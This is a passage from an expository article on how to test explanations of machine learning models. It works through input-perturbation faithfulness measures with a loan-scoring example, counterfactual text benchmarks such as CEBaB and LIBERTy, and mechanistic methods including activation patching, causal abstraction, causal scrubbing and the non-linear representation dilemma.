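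Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. They regard this as their firmest result, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year. They could not have seen a section in the main text, so this result is very weak evidence that the papers lacked one. The coders agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The closer reading of ten papers is better evidence, even though one person did it. But the lack of a dedicated section in those papers does not by itself show that they left their assumptions unstated, since "identification assumptions" sections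 are a custom of economics and a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere.

They propose a remedy that does not depend on these counts. They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They apply this to a well-known study that identified a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, for completing sentences with the right person's name. The study's causal claim depends on three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the behaviour, patching does not activate parallel pathways, and the chosen measure, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, captures the behaviour. With these assumptions written out, a critic can look for a missing pathway or try a different measure.

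## Testing claims about which inputs mattered

Anyone who can run a model can test an attribution or a rationale by changing the input and seeing what happens to the output. The standard tests all do this, but they can give opposite results for the same explanation, even for a model simple enough to write on one line.

Suppose a bank computes a risk score from three facts about a loan applicant. Let *x*₁ be 1 if a credit report shows a missed payment, *x*₂ be 1 if the bank's own records show one, and *x*₃ be 1 if the applicant's pay is low. The score is

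*s* = 0.6·(*x*₁ OR *x*₂) + 0.3·*x*₃,

where the OR term is 1 if either record shows a missed payment. Our applicant has all three problems and a score of 0.9. Removing a feature means setting it to 0, which gives these scores:

| Features left | none | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂ | *x*₁, *x*₃ | *x*₂, *x*₃ | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

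### Removing the named features, or keeping only those

In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues introduced two tests of rationales that are still in wide use. For a rationale *R* and an input *x*:

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score drops when we delete the named features, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far the score drops when we keep only those features, so lower is better, and it is 0 when they are enough to produce the original score.

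| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0 | 0.3 |
| *x*₃ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| *x*₁, *x*₂ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃ | 0.3 | 0 |

Deleting the credit report changes nothing because the bank's own records still show a missed payment. The same overdetermination caused difficulty in the previous section, with the applicant who had two problems. Low pay is therefore a better rationale than the credit report by comprehensiveness, but a worse one by sufficiency. Allowing two features in the rationale doesn't remove the conflict, because the two records of missed payments score better on comprehensiveness, while one record together with low pay scores better on sufficiency.

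Both tests are correct because one checks whether an input is necessary and the other whether it is sufficient. The credit report was not necessary for any part of the score, but it was enough to produce two-thirds of it.

Researchers also apply both tests to attributions by treating the highest-scoring features as a rationale, but they must choose how many features to include. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing layers from a language model affects explanations, computes both measures for the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens (the words and word fragments the model reads). *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity". Other papers use that word for different measures, so it is safer to compare formulas than names.

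### Testing the numbers in an attribution

Picking out the top features discards most of an attribution, which also gives each feature a number. Many attribution methods compute or approximate Shapley values, which come from the economist Lloyd Shapley's solution to the problem of dividing a joint payoff among the people who produced it. To calculate them, start with no features, add them one at a time, and record how much each one raises the score when it arrives. Do this for every possible order and take the average. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

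φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *s*(*S* with *i*) − *s*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in *S* arrive before *i*.

Three features can be added in six orders. In three of them, *x*₁ comes before *x*₂ and contributes 0.6. In the other three, it comes after *x*₂ and contributes nothing, so its average is 0.3. The same is true of *x*₂, with the roles reversed. Low pay (*x*₃) contributes 0.3 in every order. All three features therefore have the same Shapley value, although *x*₁ and *x*₃ get different scores on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

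The values add up to 0.9, the difference between the applicant's score and the score with everything removed. Some researchers use this property, called completeness, as a test of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to have this property pass trivially. Values of 0.9, 0 and 0 would also pass, so the test cannot show that an attribution has divided the total correctly.

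Shapley values are also easy to misread. Removing or adding *x*₁ changes the score by either 0.6 or 0, never by 0.3. The value of 0.3 is correct as a share of the total under Shapley's rule, but a loan officer would be wrong to take it to mean "without the credit report, the score would have been 0.3 lower."

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests an attribution as a set of predictions about such changes. The tester draws a perturbation *I* at random, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual drop in the score with the drop that the attribution predicts:

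infidelity = average of ( φ·*I* − [ *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ] )².

Here φ·*I* is the sum of each feature's attribution times the amount the tester subtracts from that feature. If a perturbation only removes features, the predicted drop is the sum of their attributions. The table compares the Shapley values with an attribution that gives all the credit to low pay.

| Removed | Actual drop | Predicted by (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | Predicted by (0, 0, 0.3) |
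|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| *x*₃ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *x*₁, *x*₂ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *x*₂, *x*₃ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the tester removes one feature at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.06 and the second attribution has a perfect 0. If the tester removes two at a time, the Shapley values stay at 0.06, but the second attribution rises to 0.12 and becomes the worse of the two. No three scores could be right for every row, because the scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ would each have to be 0 and also add up to 0.6. An attribution can't express an OR, just as it couldn't express how the numbers of legs and wings together identify a bee.

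Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues (2020), is more lenient about scale. The tester removes random sets of features of a fixed size and checks whether the sum of the removed features' scores rises and falls with the actual drop. The results on our example are even more erratic. The attribution (0, 0, 0.3) has a correlation of +1 when the sets contain one feature and −1 when they contain two. The correlation is undefined for the Shapley values, because their predictions never vary. Inputs with hundreds of features will rarely produce such extremes, but the example shows that the result can depend on the size of the removed sets.

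### Deletion and insertion curves

A third group of tests uses only an attribution's ranking of the features. For a deletion curve, the tester removes features from the highest-ranked to the lowest and plots the model's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score should fall early, leaving a small area under the curve. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with an empty or blurred input and restores features in the same order. A good ranking should then make the score rise early, leaving a large area under the curve.

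Since *x*₁ and *x*₂ are interchangeable, our example has three distinct rankings. We calculate the areas given below by joining the points with straight lines and taking the width of the whole plot as 1.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.55 |
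| *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₂ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.65 | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 |
| *x*₃, *x*₁, *x*₂ | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.55 |

The ranking with the best insertion curve has the worst deletion curve. Restoring one record of the missed payment and then low pay raises the score fastest, since the second record adds nothing. Removing both records together, or starting with low pay, lowers it fastest. The Shapley values are all equal, so they don't favour any of these rankings, and the result would depend on how the software breaks ties.

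### One requirement, left incomplete

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three such tests, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output. Their proof uses a four-feature model whose score never falls when a feature is added, so the tests can conflict even when the model behaves normally.

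They describe each test by three choices. The first is which comparison inputs to set beside the original. The second is how to assess the model's response to each comparison, and the third is how to aggregate the assessments into one number. In their notation, the faithfulness of an explanation *e* is

Faith(*e*) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν,

where ν supplies the comparisons ω, ℓ assesses them and 𝒜 aggregates the results. They rewrite eight existing tests in this form, with signs arranged so that higher is always better:

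| Test | Comparison input | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbation of the input | Minus the squared error of the predicted drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random set of fixed size replaced | Actual drop, paired with the sum of the set's scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Drop in score | Single comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features replaced, in sets of growing size | Drop in score | Mean |
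| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features randomly perturbed | Size of the change, up or down | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Minus the drop in score | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored, in sets of growing size | Score | Weighted mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | All but the top-ranked features randomly perturbed | Minus the size of the change | Mean |

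Shanklin and colleagues argue that the differences arise because people share a general requirement, that an explanation's claim about the model be accurate, which leaves open what the explanation claims. They also consider two other interpretations, that people might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or that they might agree on what to measure but use instruments with different errors. On the view they defend, a rationale leaves open whether its features were necessary or sufficient, and an attribution leaves open whether its numbers predict changes or only rank features. They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim it makes, and they try this approach on the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse.

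Other researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues cite Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who found in a 2025 study that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for networks that process graphs. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for heat maps and found that the measures do not all assess the same thing.

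The loan example supports Shanklin and colleagues on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. We know the model exactly and calculated every score without error, yet the two tests still disagreed, so more accurate measurement would not make them agree. The disagreement doesn't make faithfulness a useless notion, because we can still tell that "the score would have been lower without *x*₁" is false and that "*x*₁ alone gives a score of 0.6" is true.

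Their evidence that everyone shares one idea of faithfulness is weaker, because they include a test in their scheme only if it uses nothing from the model except its scores on inputs. This rule excludes any test based on a different idea, such as whether the computation inside the model runs as the explanation describes. For example, one program could check the credit report first and read the bank's records only if the report is clean, while another always reads both. If the programs give every applicant the same score, all eight tests give the same results for both. But our applicant's report isn't clean, so the first program never read the bank's records, and an explanation that says it did is false.

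*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) divides correctness differently, into soundness and completeness. A way of explaining a model is sound if its explanations correctly describe the model's behavior, and complete if it can explain the model's output on any input. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether attributions add up to the right total. The paper defines both properties, with measures for each, for feature importance, counterfactuals and rules. In the loan example, the rule "if the credit report shows a missed payment, the score is at least 0.6" is sound. By itself it is not complete, because it doesn't apply to an applicant whose missed payment appears only in the bank's records. The counterfactual "with a clean credit report, your score would have been lower" is unsound for our applicant.

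Soundness leaves open the question Shanklin and colleagues raise, because one still has to decide what the explanation says before checking whether the model behaves that way. Completeness, unlike the eight tests, accounts for inputs that a method doesn't explain. A method that explains only easy inputs could do well on all eight tests, because each grades only explanations already produced.

### How far the tests agree in practice

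Examples built to make measures conflict don't show how often they conflict. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely faithfulness measures agree on models that classify documents, label the entries on forms and receipts, and answer questions about a page. The researchers applied 13 attribution methods to four models and eight datasets and evaluated the results with 17 measures, some of which assess properties other than faithfulness. For each pair of faithfulness measures, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when both measures rank the methods in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

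Five measures correlated strongly with each other, among them sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the area over the perturbation curve. Removing 40 or 60 per cent of the features instead of 20 made little difference to the ranking by faithfulness correlation, unlike in the loan example. Two other measures correlated with none of the rest. One was monotonicity, which is 1 if the score changes steadily in one direction as features are replaced in order and 0 otherwise. Even a tiny reversal gives a 0, so most results were 0. The other was a version of infidelity that adds random noise to the input, which gave almost identical scores to nearly all the methods. Saifullah and colleagues consider both unsuitable for their setting. Here the disagreement does seem to be measurement error, since a test that barely distinguishes between the methods isn't measuring a different kind of faithfulness.

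The strong correlations give more reason to trust the tests' rankings of methods than their scores for single explanations, because the study compared averages over whole datasets. A method that usually finds the relevant words will score better than one that usually misses them, whether the test removes those words or keeps them. Two tests can rank methods the same way but still favor different explanations of why a particular applicant was refused.

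Occlusion performed best overall in this study. It covers one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes. Most of the faithfulness tests do something similar, and the tests used the same replacement values as the methods. This resemblance may explain some of occlusion's success, but it can't explain all of it, because raw attention weights also ranked near the top and don't involve removing any input.

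Pooling results across datasets and models can change how closely two measures of explanation quality appear to agree. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes building a predictor from a method's explanations and testing how well it reproduces the model's outputs on new data. With results from all datasets and models pooled, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.63 with faithfulness correlation and only 0.12 with infidelity. When comparisons stayed within the same dataset, model and data split, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.43. The second pair of figures is the relevant one for someone choosing an explanation method for a particular model and dataset, and it shows that the new measure is about as closely related to infidelity as to faithfulness correlation. Saifullah and colleagues also pooled their results, but they found largely the same pattern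 when they separated the three kinds of task.

### Inputs unlike anything the model has seen

All of these tests depend on what the model does with an altered input, which can be very unlike a real one, such as a review with its five most important words missing or a photograph with a grey square in the middle. If the score drops, the model may have lost information it was using, or it may just be reacting to an input unlike its training data. Researchers call this the off-distribution or out-of-distribution problem.

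This problem can arise in the loan example too. Suppose the credit report and the bank's records agreed about every applicant in the training data. Deleting *x*₁ then creates an applicant with a missed payment in one record but not the other, a combination absent from the training data. We know what our formula gives for that applicant, but a model that uses only *x*₁, or one that requires both records to show a missed payment, would have fitted the training data equally well. These models agree about every applicant like those in the data but disagree about the altered one. The deletion test correctly shows how our model would treat that combination, but that treatment may be an accident of training and may have no bearing on how the model treats real applicants.

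One remedy is retraining. Hooker and colleagues introduced a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019, in which the tester removes the highest-ranked features from the training data as well, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy it loses. The altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the new model, but the test is now about that model, and its result depends on whether the remaining data contain the same information. Suppose the original model used only *x*₁, and *x*₂ carries the same information. An explanation naming *x*₁ would be correct, but it would fail the test because a new model trained without *x*₁ would learn to use *x*₂ and lose no accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues leave retraining out of their scheme for the related reason that it changes the model and not just the input.

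Another remedy keeps the model and replaces removed features with realistic values, drawn from cases that match the features left in place. For our applicant, a realistic replacement for *x*₁ is 1, since the bank's records show a missed payment and the two always agree. The score therefore doesn't change, even in a model that uses only *x*₁. The opposite error can occur when we keep one feature and fill in the rest. Suppose the model ignores a fourth feature, part-time work, that always goes with low pay. If we keep only that feature, the realistic values we fill in include low pay, which adds 0.3 to the score. Part-time work then appears to be partly sufficient for the output, although the model ignores it. This remedy also changes the question, because it measures what we can infer about the output from a feature. That is closer to the questions about the world in the previous section than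 to the question of what the model relies on.

Saifullah and colleagues looked for the blank value that disturbs the model least. They replaced a random 10, 25, 40 or 80 per cent of the features in their test documents with various candidates and measured the loss in performance. For one model, an average image did less damage than a random image, and the special token that marks a hidden word did less damage than the padding token. They reason that all the candidates remove the information, so any extra damage probably comes from the input being unusual. This is plausible for candidates that erase everything, but it would not justify choosing a blurred image, which might do less damage because some of the original is still visible. Even the candidate that does the least damage may still disturb the model considerably.

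Every remedy either leaves some of the difficulty in place or changes the original question. Testing what this model would do without *x*₁ requires an unusual input, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several replacement values and to trust a conclusion more if it holds for all of them.

### Changing a whole concept

Many explanations cite a concept that a text can express in different words. For example, an explanation might say that a model gave a restaurant a low rating because of the service. Deleting the word "service" from the review can't test this, since the reviewer may have written about a rude waiter. An alternative test is to rewrite the review so that the service is good and everything else stays the same. This also gives the model natural text to read.

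*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large collection of such pairs for language models. The researchers started with 2,299 real restaurant reviews, paid people to change one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise), and ended up with 15,089 texts. Five other people judged how each text described each aspect and how many stars it implied. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

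The difference between the model's outputs on the two versions is the individual causal concept effect:

effect = *N*(edited review) − *N*(original review),

where *N* gives the model's score for each possible rating. The error of an explanation is the distance between this effect and the one that the explanation method estimates, averaged over many pairs.

The pairs also make it possible to compare the model's ratings with people's. When the service went from bad to good, readers' ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, while the ratings predicted by BERT, a widely used language model that Abraham and colleagues had trained on such reviews, rose by 1.42. A correct explanation of BERT has to give 1.42 as the effect of better service, because 0.98 is the effect on readers' ratings.

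Most of the explanation methods did worse than a simple baseline, and only two matched it on any of the three distance measures. The baseline finds a different real review with the aspects that the edited review would have, then compares the model's outputs on that review and the original.

Hiring people to write edits is expensive, so later work uses language models instead. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) prompts a model to change one concept in a question, leave the others alone, and then classify the new question as coherent or incoherent. A question that passes this check may still differ from the original in more than the one concept.

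Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that uncertainty in *LIBERTy* by creating both texts from a structural causal model. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. In each, equations determine the values of at least eight concepts. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes a text from those values, an invented author and a template, which is taken from a bank of interview questions or adapted from real texts. To produce the counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same author and template. They also turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words.

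This is Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals, but it measures something different from the restaurant edits. In the job-application data, gender affects the hiring label only through things like education and work experience. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore change their education too, and a screening model that used education but not gender would still show a "gender effect". The restaurant editors had to hold everything else constant, and testing whether a model treats otherwise identical men and women differently requires pairs made the same way.

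Toker and colleagues evaluated explanation methods on five models by their average error, where 0 is perfect, and by a new measure called order-faithfulness, where 1 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes on each possible output, such as whether changing race or changing education raises the probability of "qualified" more. The best method searched for a similar text that already had the changed concept, using a network trained on the same task to judge similarity. It had an error of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. Having a language model rewrite the text gave an error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, about what guessing the order at random would give. The best method did much better on DeBERTa (0.16 and 0.88), which is itself a network trained on that task, than on GPT-4o (0.48 and 0.70), so its average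 partly reflects which models were in the study.

Earlier researchers had found the opposite on the restaurant reviews, where rewriting did better than searching for similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is because language models are good at imitating the small edits people make to short reviews, which that benchmark used as its standard. Their own standard has a similar weakness because its comparison texts are synthetic. When GPT-4o rewrites a statement to change one concept, it may also alter unrelated phrases, and the benchmark includes the effect of those changes in the concept's effect. A method's rank on either benchmark is therefore evidence of how well it handles the kind of rewriting in that benchmark. Someone who wants to test an explanation should first check that the paired texts differ in the way the explanation describes.

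## Testing claims about mechanisms inside the model

Tests that change only the inputs cannot distinguish two programs that reach the same outputs by different steps. To test a claim about how a model computes its output, an experimenter has to change something inside it and let the rest of the computation run.

### Ablation

In an ablation, the experimenter overwrites a component's output, runs the model and measures how much its behaviour changes. If a language model answers 99 per cent of a set of questions correctly before the ablation and 60 per cent after it, the component contributed to those answers under the conditions of the test.

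When a test replaces a unit's output, the result depends on the replacement value. Suppose a unit outputs about 10 on every input and the next layer subtracts 10. Setting the unit to zero shifts everything after it and may ruin the model's answers, although the unit carries no information about the input. Replacing its output with its average over many inputs changes almost nothing.

Replacing a unit's output with its average can also mislead. If a unit outputs +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its average is near 0, a value that later layers never received from it in training. Resampling ablation avoids this by using the unit's output on another, randomly chosen input. But half of those inputs will have a subject with the same grammatical number and so change nothing, which makes the average effect half as large as that of switching singular to plural. Readers therefore need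 to know what replaced the unit's output to interpret an ablation result.

A small effect from removing a component is also hard to interpret, because the component may have contributed to the model's output before it was removed. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect" in language models, in which other components make up for the removed one.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a second input chosen for the purpose. For example, a language model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". If we change the giver in the second sentence to Juana, the right continuation becomes "Kristi". Call the original prompt clean and the other one altered. The procedure is:

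1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and record the output.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but at one site, such as the sixth layer's activations at the last word, insert the stored activations from the clean run. Let the model recompute everything that follows.
4. Compare the outputs using a metric, such as the model's score for "Juana" minus its score for "Kristi".

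Suppose the metric is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the altered prompt and 1.5 after the patch. The patch has restored (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 75 per cent, of the difference. Repeating this for every layer and word shows which sites matter most.

A patch that restores the clean answer is evidence that the site carries enough of the difference between the prompts to bring that answer back. The experimenter can also do the reverse and insert altered activations into the clean run. If this breaks the answer, the answer depended on that site while the rest of the model was intact. Either test can miss a component that matters, because breaking it does nothing if another component also supplies the answer, and restoring it does nothing if the model needs another component restored too.

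The choice of altered prompt limits what patching can find. Both prompts about the mango introduce the same two people, so a component that records who is present has the same activations in both runs. Patching that component has no effect, even if the model needs it to answer. To find it, the experimenter needs an altered prompt with different people.

The measured effect also depends on the metric. A patch that moves the score difference from −3 to −0.5 has restored about 42 per cent of it, but the model still answers "Kristi", so a metric that counts right answers would show no effect.

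A result may also fail to carry over to new prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues (2024) as evidence that a circuit can account for a behaviour on the test prompts but be brittle on others. Patching also doesn't establish what the site computes, since a site that restores the name "Juana" might hold the name itself or only the order of the names.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

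To test a claim about what a network computes, researchers write the claim down as an algorithm and intervene on both. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this as

τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)),

where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the algorithm.

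This equation requires the two systems to agree, but, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, it does not specify where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A constructive abstraction specifies this by assigning each variable a non-overlapping part of the network and a rule for reading the variable's value from that part.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a small network that they built by hand. It receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike in one respect, namely that both match or both differ. The algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the two results. In the network, two units receive the first pair, *x*₁ and *x*₂:

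*H*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂);  *H*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁).

Both units are 0 if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to the two units together rather than either one alone, and it is true if *H*₁ equals *H*₂.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers usually test such a correspondence with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input, replace the activations in the part that supposedly holds a variable with that part's activations on a source input, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

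Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and we think that it computes *a* + *b* first and then adds *c*. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7). The partial sum on the source input is 4 + 5 = 9. If we put this into the base run, where *c* is 3, the algorithm predicts an output of 12. A rival algorithm computes *b* + *c* first, so the site would hold 5 + 7 = 12 on the source input. Adding the base value of *a*, which is 1, gives 13. The experiment can therefore tell these two algorithms apart, but other source inputs give different results:

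| Source input | Predicted output if the site holds *a* + *b* | Predicted output if it holds *b* + *c* | Predicted output if it holds *a* + *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 9, 7) | 16 | 17 | 13 |

The source (4, 5, 6) is useless for distinguishing the three algorithms because they all predict 12. The predictions for *a* + *b* and *b* + *c* are the same whenever *a* and *c* change by the same amount between base and source, and here both rise by 3. An output of 12 would seem to confirm our algorithm but would be no evidence against the other two.

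Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such tests that the algorithm predicts correctly:

IIA = (number of pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's) / (number of pairs tested).

Suppose the site really holds *b* + *c* and we test the false hypothesis that it holds *a* + *b*. On the three pairs in the table, the network outputs 13, 12 and 17, while the hypothesis predicts 12, 12 and 16. The hypothesis is right once, so its IIA is 33 per cent. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, it will be right on only 6.7 per cent of pairs on average. But if the experimenter uses only pairs in which *a* and *c* change by the same amount, it will score 100 per cent. How informative an IIA figure is therefore depends on the pairs used. We also need to compare the figure with the score from guessing, which is 50 per cent for a network that answers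 yes or no equally often.

### Variables spread over many units

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of units. Suppose a network stores the partial sum *S* = *a* + *b* and the number *c* in two units like this:

*h*₁ = 0.8*S* − 0.6*c*;  *h*₂ = 0.6*S* + 0.8*c*.

It then outputs 0.2*h*₁ + 1.4*h*₂, which equals *S* + *c*. *h*₁ and *h*₂ are 0.6 and 4.2 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and 3 and 11 on the source input (4, 5, 7). Replacing only *h*₁ in the base run with its source value gives 6.48, and replacing only *h*₂ gives 15.52, so neither swap produces the predicted 12.

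The network does use the partial sum, however, and we can recover it as *S* = 0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂, with *c* = 0.8*h*₂ − 0.6*h*₁ as the second coordinate. We convert the base activations to *S* and *c*, replace *S* = 3 with the source's value of 9, keep *c* = 3 and convert back. The units now hold 5.4 and 7.8, and the output is exactly 12.

The alignment map is the function that converts activations into new coordinates. It must be reversible so that the experimenter can convert the edited coordinates back into activations. The map in this example is a rotation, which keeps all distances the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that such a map was needed for networks trained on the task with two pairs of objects. Earlier experiments had found no set of units that matched the algorithm's variables, but rotating a layer's activations revealed those variables.

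Researchers usually don't know the right rotation in advance, but they can find one by training, using a method called distributed alignment search. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets, and a computer adjusts the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in training. Training rewards the same agreement that the test measures, so a powerful enough map might produce that agreement itself.

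### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes one part of a network and leaves the rest alone, so it may not reveal that a hypothesis has left something out. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is stricter because it replaces everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still works.

One hypothesis about the adding network is that site P holds only *a* + *b*, site Q holds only *c*, and no other component matters. To test it on the input (1, 2, 3), we can fill P with its activations on any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8). We can fill Q from any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 6, 3), and every other component from inputs chosen at random. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. If P instead holds *b* + *c* and Q holds *a*, the output is 8 + 7 = 15. In a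 larger network, the experimenter applies the same rule to the components that feed P and Q, and so on back to the input. The score is the share of the model's original performance that remains after these replacements.

Causal scrubbing isn't stricter in every respect. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) found that causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and a third method each accept some hypotheses that another rejects. For example, suppose P in the adding network holds only the sum *a* + *b*, but the hypothesis is that it holds *a* and *b* separately. Scrubbing would fill P only from inputs that begin with 1 and 2, so the output would stay at 6 and the hypothesis would pass. An interchange intervention would have to change *a* without changing *b*, which is impossible at a site that holds only their sum,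 so the hypothesis would fail.

### Can every algorithm fit every network?

The most serious objection to causal abstraction concerns the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The proof depends on five assumptions:

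- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm fits into the network. Its variables can go into the layers in the right order, with one unit for each variable and at least one unit left over in every layer.
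- The network gives the correct answer on every ordinary input.

The adding network illustrates the proof. Because no two inputs share the same activations, the activations at a layer identify the input, and an unrestricted map can compute any fact about the input from them. Suppose the map puts *a* + *b* in one coordinate and a complete record of the input in the others. An interchange intervention then creates a combination that no real input produces, such as a partial sum of 9 next to the record of (1, 2, 3). To continue the run, the map has to convert this combination back into activations. The network's ordinary behaviour does not determine which ones, so we can choose activations from which the network outputs 12. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

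We can do the same for the rival algorithm by putting *b* + *c* in the first coordinate. The map then sends the combination of 12 and the record of (1, 2, 3) to activations from which the network outputs 13. Both algorithms now have an IIA of 100 per cent on the same network, however it adds its numbers, because we built the right answers into each map. Sutter and colleagues build such maps layer by layer for algorithms with any number of variables, so that each layer keeps the information that later ones need.

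They consider the assumptions reasonable. They show that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely lose no information when their weights are random and numbers have unlimited precision. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They first used a small network that had learned the task with two pairs of objects. When the maps were rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the algorithm's variables were harder to find there. But with a non-linear map, itself a ten-layer network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent.

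They then studied indirect object identification, the task in the mango sentence. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm uses this variable to choose between the two names. They tested Pythia models, which are openly available language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. IIA reached 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models could not do the task even after training, but non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with them, though less accurately. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout the model's training.

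The results on models that cannot do the task violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so they are not examples of it. They are more damaging in practice because they show that ordinary training can find a map that supplies an ability the model lacks. Training did not always find a map that worked. One algorithm for the task with pairs copies the first object and computes the answer from it, and its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the network seemed to retain the information. A low IIA, like a high one, may therefore reflect the map more than the network.

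### Replies to the objection

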